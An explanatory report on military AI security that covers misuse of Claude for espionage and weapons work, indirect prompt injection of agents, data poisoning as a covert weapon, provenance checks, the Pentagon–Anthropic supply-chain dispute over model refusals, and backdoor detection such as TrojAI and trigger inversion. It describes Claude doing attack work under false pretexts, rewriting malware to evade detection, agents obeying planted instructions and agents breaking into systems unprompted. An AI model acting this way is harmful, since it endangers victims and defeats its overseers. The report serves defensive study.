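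The operators picked the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators relied mostly on standard open-source tools. They stepped in to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

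Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in the campaign and that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* relays scepticism among security specialists about the percentage. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace and volume of requests and does not define a unit of work, so nobody else can check it. Attackers also have to decide how far to rely on a learned system. The campaign's main weakness was that Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to verify everything it claimed.

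By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working among criminals, lone activists and other states' spies. The group that stole the drone kit had automated its response to detection. When a security product recognised one of its malicious programs, Claude rewrote the program until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders who search for known malicious code will therefore detect less than they used to.

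The September report also describes how an actor that Anthropic links to Iran used Claude to prepare targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region. The actor gathered the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, queries for commercial satellite images, public websites that revealed naval movements, and the names of US personnel from captions on military photographs. It also had Claude catalogue known weaknesses in the satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial controls found on ships. All of this information was public, and Claude's contribution was to collect and sort it. Anthropic's account concerns naval forces, although later commentary has described the case as Iran using commercial models to target US bases. The account does not connect the handbooks to any strike.

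Other evidence also supports the claims about Iran's hackers, but not those about targeting. Fortune (2026) cites a Google report that Iranian hackers used its Gemini model to research targets, write more convincing phishing messages and help build hacking tools. The security company Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* also describes Iranian use of language models for phishing and influence operations.

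Several other actors in Anthropic's report used Claude to build weapons software. A group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. A China-based researcher built software that ranked air-defence sites for suppression, and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A team in Russia, which Anthropic takes to be freelancers, worked on a swarm of attack drones designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. The team collected Ukrainian combat footage from the internet to teach the drones to tell friend from enemy. That made their system easy to poison, because Ukrainians could have doctored the footage before publishing it.

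In June 2026, the Pentagon put the responsibility for preventing such misuse on suppliers. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example. He said companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about the weaponisation potential of their models. Apart from one case of distillation, the misuse that Anthropic has documented involved less capable models than Mythos, so a policy that guards only the most powerful models would have missed nearly all of it.

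Suppliers also cannot prevent all misuse of their models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. But the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, and the China-based researcher ran another model on an internal network. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developers have published its parameters, and use it where no supplier is monitoring it. A security executive told Fortune that this is the safer choice for a country under sanctions.

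How much an enemy loses by making that choice depends on the task. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared the company's models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. In one test, the models had to identify where a photograph was taken. In another, they wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and had 12 practice launches to improve it. Anthropic counted the hits.

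| Model | Availability | Typical (median) error in placing a photograph | Hits on a parked, conspicuous car | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted | 37 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Restricted | 47 km | 53% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Customers | 181 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Customers | 384 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone | 385 km | 15% | 1.6% |

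In simulations, Kimi K3 was well behind Claude Opus 5 at steering drones, though no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Losing access to Claude would therefore hinder a weapons builder considerably. It would hinder an analyst less, because Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of photographs within a kilometre, almost as many as Opus 5 (18%). The very best players of a similar guessing game have a median error of 151 km. In a third test, the models used a week of someone's posts to locate their home, and Kimi K3's median error was 26 km, against 22 km for Opus 5.

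### Agents that follow planted instructions

An AI agent can often search for data, open files, send messages and run programs. It processes its user's request and the contents of every document it opens as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text in a document. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a document, and the agent may follow it after opening the file. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

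The attacker needs only to plant an instruction where an agent with useful permissions will look, and needs no access to the model, its training data or the victim's network. In the experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues, false data led research agents to wrong conclusions, whereas a planted instruction can make an agent act. The agent may answer the user's question well while copying a file elsewhere. Since it uses its own valid credentials, the access log looks normal too.

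ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an article promoting a defence conference, summarises two demonstrations. In one, researchers used a planted instruction to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. In the other, they took control of a smart home through Gemini. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the methods that opportunistic criminals use against internet-facing AI tools, but gives no details. Neither source describes an attack on a military agent, but the Pentagon offers both ChatGPT and Gemini on GenAI.mil. An agent that sorts captured documents or foreign news for an intelligence service would be especially exposed, because the enemy writes much of that material.

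An agent can also do harm without a planted instruction. In 2026, developers' own agents broke into outside systems with no enemy directing them, so an investigator who finds that a military agent has misbehaved can't assume that an enemy caused it.

### The case for poisoning a rival's systems

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues for poisoning as a state weapon. He says that China and Russia increasingly depend on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and that poison takes little effort to plant and a great deal to find. A poisoned recognition system might mistake American vehicles for something else. Even if the enemy suspected a problem and kept using the system, he writes, it would perform worse. If the enemy stopped trusting it,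 officers would have to go back to slower human decisions.

Conti would run the operations as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a finding by the president and notice to Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead and the Pentagon would provide technical help, much as it supported the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The operations could take place in peacetime, as preparation for a possible war. He thinks recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme would have the best chance of success, but would also be the hardest and riskiest method. The alternatives are a backdoor or small distortions that build up slowly enough to escape notice.

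Conti also wants planners to follow the main principles of the law of war, as policy where they are not legally binding. Distinction would require them to poison only systems with military purposes. Proportionality would require triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, to limit harm to civilians. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage, and Conti warns against overclaiming here because poison may make misidentification more likely but cannot ensure it.

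That caution matters more than he allows, because the attacker can't test the weapon. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival trains on the poisoned data, a 50% chance that the backdoor then survives later training, and an 80% chance that a surviving backdoor hides any given marked vehicle. The chance that the poison hides that vehicle is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. But the first two conditions hold or fail for all the vehicles together, so there is a 75% chance that the marking protects none of them, and the commander can't know beforehand whether it will. Willingness to drive past the enemy's drones on that basis would not be justified trust.

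Conti's two benefits, deceiving the enemy and demoralising it, are also hard to obtain together. A hidden backdoor works only while the enemy trusts its system, but the enemy loses confidence only after it suspects tampering, and it can then retrain or replace the model.

The choice of method also affects civilians. A backdoor that makes marked American vehicles register as "no vehicle" would mostly prevent strikes. Slow, general degradation would make the system worse at telling all objects apart, including lorries and launchers, so an enemy that kept using it could hit more civilians. Conti's own principles therefore favour narrow backdoors over general degradation, although he recommends both. He does foresee that if a corrupted system killed civilians, the rival could blame the United States, especially if it had found evidence of interference.

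### What the law covers

International law regulates data poisoning mainly according to when it happens and its likely effects. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen (2024), in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They say they do not advocate doing so.

Corn and Jensen start with the UN Charter's ban on the use of force between states and conclude that poisoning is unlikely to amount to force. It could still break the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. They argue that coercion depends more on what the poisoner means to achieve than on the nature of the data or the act of corrupting it. Poisoning that aims to dictate China's decisions may be unlawful, while a narrower operation may not be.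 They would judge each case separately, with little state practice to go on.

They find no rule that forbids sabotage as such and point out that states have long used it in peacetime. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany destroyed two million tons of war supplies in New York harbour. They say that in the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union acquire doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster.

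Samuel White (2026), in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, doubts that such precedents fit data poisoning. Contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol soon damages a recognisable object, with little effect on civilians. Poisoned data may cause harm years later and elsewhere, and may be impossible to remove completely.

White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, thinks the law works reasonably well once a war has begun. Poisoning data during an armed conflict may count as an attack if the poisoner can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, even if the harm is delayed or indirect. Corrupting a targeting system so that it fires on the wrong buildings could well be an attack, while corrupting a forecast so that spare tyres arrive late probably would not be. If the operation is an attack, the poisoner must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid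 disproportionate harm and take precautions.

Most poisoning has to happen before an armed conflict begins, because it must reach the data before the developers train the model. The law of war applies only during armed conflict, and White argues that harm in a later war does not bring the earlier act within it. An engineer who poisons a rival's recogniser in 2026 has therefore not carried out an attack in the legal sense, even if the recogniser causes deaths in 2030. The force that uses the recogniser in 2030 must still obey the law of war in full, so it has a legal as well as a military reason to check its systems. Human rights law may restrain some poisoning that foreseeably affects civilians, but it applies weakly across borders and depends on showing who was responsible.

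Other lawyers have covered parts of the problem. According to White, Major Emily Bobenrieth found that data poisoning falls within a legal gap, and Jonathan Kwik analysed it as one of several countermeasures against AI.

White proposes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties on war under which basic principles of humanity still protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. He would consider whether a state could foresee harm to civilian systems, how essential those systems are and whether the damage is reversible. The orthodox view is that the clause is part of the law of war and so does not apply in peacetime. White accepts that even if states extended the clause to peacetime, it would provide no precise rules and no means of enforcing them. For now, restraint in peacetime depends mostly on national policy, such as the principles Conti recommends, and on any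 agreements between states.

### Poison in shared data

Conti's safeguards assume that poison stays where the attacker puts it. White objects mainly that modern datasets are mixed, reused and shared between civilian and military users, so poison meant for one system can reach hospitals, aid agencies or infrastructure. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describe how widely armed forces have adopted decision-support systems. These systems generally work better with more data, so their owners have a reason to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. Bresnick and Probasco warn that a state trying only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation.

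The strength of this objection depends on where the poison is inserted. A few hundred doctored pictures in a closed military collection are unlikely to reach a hospital, whereas those in a public collection reach everyone who trains on it. But poisoning a closed collection requires a recruited insider, while the cheap, easily repeated operations that Conti presents as the weapon's attraction use public data. An operation will therefore rarely be both cheap and well aimed.

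A narrow trigger is Conti's best answer, since a backdoor does nothing in a civilian model that never encounters the trigger. But if forty developers use a poisoned public dataset and only one of them works for the rival's army, the other thirty-nine may have the same backdoor in their models, and anyone who learns the trigger can use it. Some of those models may belong to the attacker's own side. Conti himself warns that the United States is particularly vulnerable to poisoning because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

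As an example of the danger of escalation, Bresnick and Probasco describe how the US military almost boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, drawing on signals intelligence and public data, led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. They present this as a risk of combining different kinds of data and do not suggest that anyone had tampered with the data. A wrong output can therefore bring two nuclear powers close to a confrontation, and someone who wanted that result might produce it by planting false records.

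Researchers disagree about how much AI adds to this danger. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, warns that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability and says the problem has received little attention. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, concludes that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not a system uses AI. But it adds that the speed and opacity of AI make misjudgement more likely.

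The second view is reassuring if poison makes a system miss a few vehicles, but less so if it causes a massacre, because the damage and casualties would be severe and nobody could quickly establish who was at fault. A government that finds poison in its targeting system in peacetime can't tell how much more poison it has missed. It may also conclude that the other side is preparing for war, which will be partly true if the poisoner has followed Conti's plan.

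Conti accepts that poisoning could erode global trust in AI but thinks that protecting American service members justifies it. But much of the harm would fall on his own side. A government that has poisoned a public dataset can't warn its allies, its hospitals or most of its own armed forces without exposing the operation. Once states are known to poison shared data, everyone who uses such data has to allow for it, even in datasets that nobody has poisoned.

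## Checking where the data and the model came from

Test scores cannot rule out a backdoor, so a buyer also needs evidence about who supplied the data and the model and who could have changed them on the way. Provenance is the record of those facts. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations, including defence contractors, on keeping that record and protecting the data.

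Suppose a military force fine-tunes a public pretrained model to find vehicles in 40,000 commercial satellite images that a contractor's 20 employees have labelled.

### Listing the parts

The developers first list everything that shapes the detector's behaviour: the pretrained model, the images, the labels, the software that crops and resizes the images, and the channel that will deliver updates. Beside each item they record who could have changed it. For the images, that includes the satellite company's staff, anyone who has broken into its archive, and the enemy units on the ground. The entry for the pretrained model is much vaguer, because its makers probably collected data from thousands of strangers. The NSA advises buyers to trace the training data of a model and of every earlier model it was built from.

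A list like this exposes overlooked parts, such as a dataset that an engineer added without approval or a model uploaded under a name close to a trusted one. It can't include anything that a supplier conceals or doesn't know about.

A bill of materials for AI is a supplier's list, in a standard form, of what went into a system. In ordinary software, such a bill names every component so that owners can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The AI version adds the base model, the datasets and the training steps. It is most useful after delivery. If someone discovers in 2028 that an image collection was already poisoned in 2026, a force with bills for all its systems can look up which ones used it, while a force without them has to ask every supplier. But a bill only identifies the components, so it can list a poisoned dataset correctly without revealing that it is poisoned.

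The NSA's guidance overlaps with much of this, recommending documented sources and formal certificates from suppliers. But it is only advice, so no force has to demand a bill of materials. Unless a force's own procurement rules require one, its buyers have to write the requirement into the contract.

### Fixing the content with hashes and signatures

Next, the developers make sure that nobody can alter the listed files unnoticed. When a file arrives, they record its cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the file. They compute the hash again before each use and check that it matches. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a hash from a sound modern formula.

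Hashes also protect against an attacker who buys lapsed web domains and changes the pictures at the old addresses. If the dataset's curators published a hash of each original picture, anyone who downloads a substitute can see that it doesn't match and discard it. Hashes don't help with text scraped from the open web, because nobody recorded an original version for comparison.

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace its recorded hash. Digital signatures prevent this. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Nobody can sign an altered file without the secret key. The NSA wants the original data signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it.

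It also recommends a ledger to which people can add entries but whose old entries they can't change. One common design computes each entry's hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash formula and hₙ is the hash. If someone rewrites an old entry, every later hash changes, so a person outside the project who has kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. Under the NSA's advice, developers give even a cropped or rotated copy of an image its own entry if they keep it. They check the database's certificate before each training run, and if it fails, they abort the run and audit the whole database.

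A valid signature proves that a file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the file was clean at the time. If one of the contractor's employees labels launchers "no vehicle" before the contractor signs the labels, the signature will still be valid. The makers of the pretrained model may also have signed it without knowing that it contained a backdoor. Hashes and signatures therefore protect against outsiders and later tampering, but not against poisoning that happened before signing or against insiders who are entitled to sign.

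### Screening the images and labels

Developers have to examine the data to find poison that was there from the start. They can look for outliers, which are images that differ statistically from the rest, using tools such as the patch detector AutoDetect. To find suspect labels, they can train a trial model on part of the collection, have it label the remainder, and flag the images where its high-confidence label differs from the contractor's. Both methods can miss poisoned images that are correctly labelled and altered too slightly to stand out.

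Checking labels by hand is slow, but a modest sample goes a long way. Suppose one of the 20 labellers works for the enemy and has marked 250 images of launchers "no vehicle". The force's own analysts relabel 1,000 images chosen at random. They can expect about six of the 250 in their sample, and the chance of drawing none is only

(1 − 250/40,000)^1000 ≈ 0.2%

Recognising the six as sabotage is harder. If honest labellers get 2% of images wrong, the sample will also contain about 20 innocent mistakes. But if the 20 labellers did equal shares, each labelled about 50 of the sampled images, so an honest labeller will have made about one mistake and the saboteur about seven. The analysts can make this comparison only if the ledger records who labelled each image. An enemy who controlled all 20 accounts could spread the planted errors evenly, and the remaining clue would be that those errors all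 hide launchers.

Some of the NSA's other suggestions look weaker against a determined enemy. For data from the open web, it proposes trusting a picture and its caption only when the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to plant the pair on all those sites, which is harder, but an operation as large as the Pravda network could do it. The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small quantity of poisoned data, but later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that developers should not count on this.

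Training data on the scale of the web is the hardest case. The guidance says nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering it, and calls the work a "best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

The developers also need a reference set that none of these suppliers has touched. The force photographs vehicles itself, has its own staff label the pictures and stores them on a separate system, where nobody uses them for training. Screening tools can use the set as a clean standard, and developers can use it to test whether the finished detector makes errors on a particular vehicle. If the detector finds the launcher in all 300 reference pictures of one, its failure rate on similar pictures is probably below about 1%, though it could still have a backdoor. The force should keep the pictures secret, because an attacker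 who had them could check that a poisoned detector would pass the test.

### Repeating the checks at each retraining

Every retraining gives an enemy another chance to poison the data, so the NSA advises cleaning the data before any process that adjusts a model's parameters. The developers should also compare each new version with the first approved one as well as with its predecessor. If they checked only against the predecessor and accepted any drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point, an enemy could lower the detector's accuracy by half a point each month, pass every monthly check, and reduce it by six points in a year.

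The guidance's rule of thumb for such declines is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, in which real conditions come to differ from the training data, while sudden change is more likely to be an attack. That may be true of most intrusions, but Conti recommends slow distortions, which an operator following the rule would mistake for drift. Adding new pictures to the reference set helps identify the cause. If the detector gets worse on the new pictures but not on the old ones, the terrain or the vehicles have probably changed. If it gets worse on the old ones too, the fault is in the retraining.

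After all these steps, the force can verify some links in the chain and has to trust people for the rest.

| Link | What the force can verify | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | The file is the one its makers released | The makers, and everyone whose data they used |
| Satellite images | The files have not changed since the company signed them | The company's handling before that, and that the enemy didn't stage the scene |
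| Contractor's labels | Who applied each label, and the error rate in a sample | Labels outside the sample |
| Processing and training software | The code is the version that the force reviewed | Reviewers, and administrators who can change both code and logs |
| Updates | Each one passed the same checks as the original | The same people as before, each time |

The force can spend money to reduce some of this trust. It can buy a second company's image of the same place, or pay two contractors to label the same pictures independently. It can do least about the data used to train the pretrained model. A certificate from the model's makers helps only a little, because the NSA's version covers only data *known* to be compromised, and the makers may not know that theirs is.

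One partial remedy is to build a second detector on an unrelated base model and compare the outputs. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models so that the sound ones outvote a poisoned one. The vote gives little protection if all the models were trained on the same public dataset.

### Open, closed or trained in house

For the base model, the force can choose an open-weight model, a closed commercial one, or one that it trains itself on classified data.

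With an open-weight model, the force holds the parameters. It can use a hash to check that the file hasn't changed, run the model on an isolated network, examine it for as long as it likes and keep using it whatever happens to the supplier. But the enemy can download the same file and search it for weaknesses. The developer may also have released the parameters without the training data, in which case the force may know no more about the model's origins than it would with a closed model.

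An enemy can't get a copy of a closed commercial model unless someone steals it. The model may also be much more capable, as Anthropic's own drone tests suggested. The supplier is a known company that can sign certificates and answer questions after a failure. But it usually keeps the parameters and data to itself, so the force has fewer ways to check what it has bought.

Training in house comes closest to what Taddeo and colleagues recommend. In March 2026, press reports described a Pentagon plan to train models on classified data. Such data are harder for outsiders to poison and better suited to military tasks than public images, but insiders can still alter them and the enemy can stage what cameras record. The NSA also warns that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model's outputs, so a model trained on secrets may reveal them to users who lack clearance. If training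 starts from a commercial or public model, the origin of the data that model was first trained on is still unknown.

For the vehicle detector, the best choice is probably an open-weight base with the force's own images and labels, since the task is narrow and the force can test the detector thoroughly. Few forces could train a general chatbot from scratch, so most will depend on a supplier and must decide how far to trust it.

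### What a supplier can do to a fielded model

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over this question. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records much of the evidence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and later a dedicated version called Claude Gov. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, partly because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened either to exclude the company or to compel it to supply Claude without limits. In March 2026 he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

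Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data. In his account, the Pentagon would be running a black box that a hostile party controlled and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic replied with evidence that the government did not rebut. The company gives the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and after deployment Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down that copy or see what users ask it. The parameters stay fixed, so to change the model Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The two bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

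The government then dropped its claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It argued instead that Anthropic's public hostility made it impossible to trust the company with the integrity of its models. In Wood's terms, the government's argument had moved from performance trust to moral trust.

On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law in question covers covert sabotage by an "adversary", not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

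The judge also noted that nothing in the record explained why testing before deployment would miss hidden biases. Hidden triggers are one reason it might, but they are a risk with every supplier. The government gave no evidence that Anthropic had planted a backdoor or meant to.

A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the second law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates.

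The majority also relied on past conduct. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a real operation could cost lives. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a milder account of what appear to be the same incidents. According to the order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. According to Steptoe, the dissenting appeals judge would have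 required malicious intent under the second law too.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. A permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second still allows the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

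The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. A supplier that delivers a fixed copy of a model to an isolated network can't access it during an operation, and a buyer can confirm this by inspecting the connections. But the supplier has already decided how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Testing the model on its intended tasks before deployment will reveal many of those refusals.

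The supplier can also decline to provide the next version. The fielded copy would keep working but slowly fall behind as equipment and tactics changed. In this case the customer, the Pentagon, ended the relationship and gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A force that may have to replace a model that quickly needs a second one that has already passed the same checks.

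## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

A buyer often receives a model as a single file, without its training data. Provenance records and ordinary test scores can't rule out a backdoor, but the buyer can still examine the model's parameters, search for inputs that make it misbehave, and inspect its internal calculations as it runs.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of the problem an inspector faces. Developers train a small language model to name capital cities and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. The finished model still gets about 88% of ordinary test questions right, as it would without the backdoor. When the phrase comes first, the model repeats the user's mistake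 almost every time. An inspector has almost no chance of guessing the phrase, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases and the attacker may have used a longer one.

### The TrojAI programme

The fullest public record of attempts to find such backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA started the programme in 2020 and widened it in 2022 to include repair. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), explains that the programme assumed an outside party had trained the model and that inspectors would see only the finished model. Screening training data was mostly outside the programme's scope.

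The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, set the tests. For each round it built a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and published some with labels showing which had backdoors. Research teams used these to develop detectors, then sent them to NIST, which ran them on unpublished test models, on machines without a network connection, and returned the scores. This prevented the teams from studying the test models by hand. For most rounds, NIST also held back a further set of models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test models through repeated submissions.

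NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. They began with image classifiers in 2020, then moved on to models that analyse text, find objects in images, recognise malware, or are trained by reinforcement learning to play simple games. They added large language models in 2024. In later rounds, they released fewer example models to learn from, in some cases one clean and one backdoored, because a real inspector rarely has hundreds of similar models to compare.

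The main score was the ROC-AUC, the measure on which AutoDetect scored 0.941. Here it is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A buyer also needs a threshold for how suspicious a model must look to fail the inspection, which the ROC-AUC doesn't provide.

### Looking for oddities in the parameters

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces that a backdoor has left in a model's parameters, also called weights. The inspector starts with many models already known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, a program computes summary figures, such as the largest, smallest and average parameter and how widely the values spread. It also computes singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The inspector trains a small classifier to tell clean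 models from backdoored ones using these figures, then applies it to the suspect model. The method is usually quick because it doesn't run any pictures or text through the suspect model.

A team at the University of California San Diego found that hidden behaviour can leave a trace in the last layer of an image classifier, where each label has its own row of parameters. If a trigger makes the model give every kind of picture the same label, that label has to cover a much wider range of inputs than the others, so the parameters in its row tend to have an unusually large sum. A standard outlier test can identify the row.

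A classifier built on such statistics scored 0.99 on two rounds of malware detectors and 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text, but only 0.72 on a third malware round. Another version replaced the summaries with the individual parameters that best separated clean models from backdoored ones. It scored 0.96 on one round of object detectors and 0.52, barely better than guessing, on the next.

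A suspect model is easier to test if the inspector has the original from which the supplier fine-tuned it, because the inspector can then subtract one set of parameters from the other and study the changes. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the parameters by size partly solves this. It raised the score on one set of digit recognisers from 0.54 to 0.87, but it also discards information about position, and it lowered the score on some models with a common base from 1.0 to 0.80.

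Weight analysis also tends to become less reliable as models grow. A larger network has more spare parameters, so an attacker can spread the backdoor over many small changes, and an inspector needs more example models to recognise them. An attacker who knows how the analysis works can also adjust the parameters to look normal. Even when the analysis correctly flags a model, the buyer gets only a probability that it contains a backdoor, and no trigger to show the supplier.

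### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion produces that evidence when it works. The inspector searches for a small change to the input that forces the model into a particular wrong answer. For an image classifier, the search is:

for each label y\*, choose δ to minimise the average of L(θ; x ⊕ δ, y\*) over many pictures x, plus λ × size(δ)

Here x ⊕ δ is the picture x with the patch δ pasted on, and the parameters θ again stay fixed. L is the model's error when y\* is treated as the right answer, so a low value means the patch pushes the model towards y\*. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

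The inspector starts with some clean pictures and an arbitrary patch. A program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the error, adjusts the patch slightly and repeats. It then does the same for the other labels. Suppose a patch must cover a third of the picture to make a vehicle recogniser output "tank" or "lorry", but a patch the size of a number plate is enough to make it output "no vehicle". The inspector would suspect a backdoor and could paste the small patch on new pictures to confirm that it works. An enemy with a stolen model can run almost the same search to design a paint scheme.

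The search is slow when there are many labels. K-Arm, a tool from Purdue University, speeds it up by concentrating on the labels whose patches are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known tools. Object detectors take longer to scan because they label many areas of each picture. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. Another Purdue tool, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising areas early, and it correctly classified 94% of 594 test models.

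Text needs a different approach, because a program can't change a word by a small amount as it can a pixel. The Purdue team replaced the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. The program adjusts the weights until a few likely trigger words dominate. For large language models, the team searched for the attacker's chosen output instead. A model trained to produce one fixed sentence will often complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. The team's scanner, BAIT, tries each word or word fragment as a starting point and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability across many ordinary prompts.

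The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each family of methods in selected rounds.

| Round | Kind of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | – | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Text classifiers | – | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.86 |
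| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detectors of malicious phone apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of hostile network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Some entries in the last column come from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For the game-playing agents, for example, the detector measured how small changes in the agent's observations would alter its choices. In a game with lava, a backdoored agent lacked the usual aversion to walking into it.

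The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only twelve models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that caught all six could still have a true catch rate as low as 61%, at the usual 95% confidence level. BAIT's average score of 0.98 across 125 models is stronger evidence, although the Purdue team made most of those models itself.

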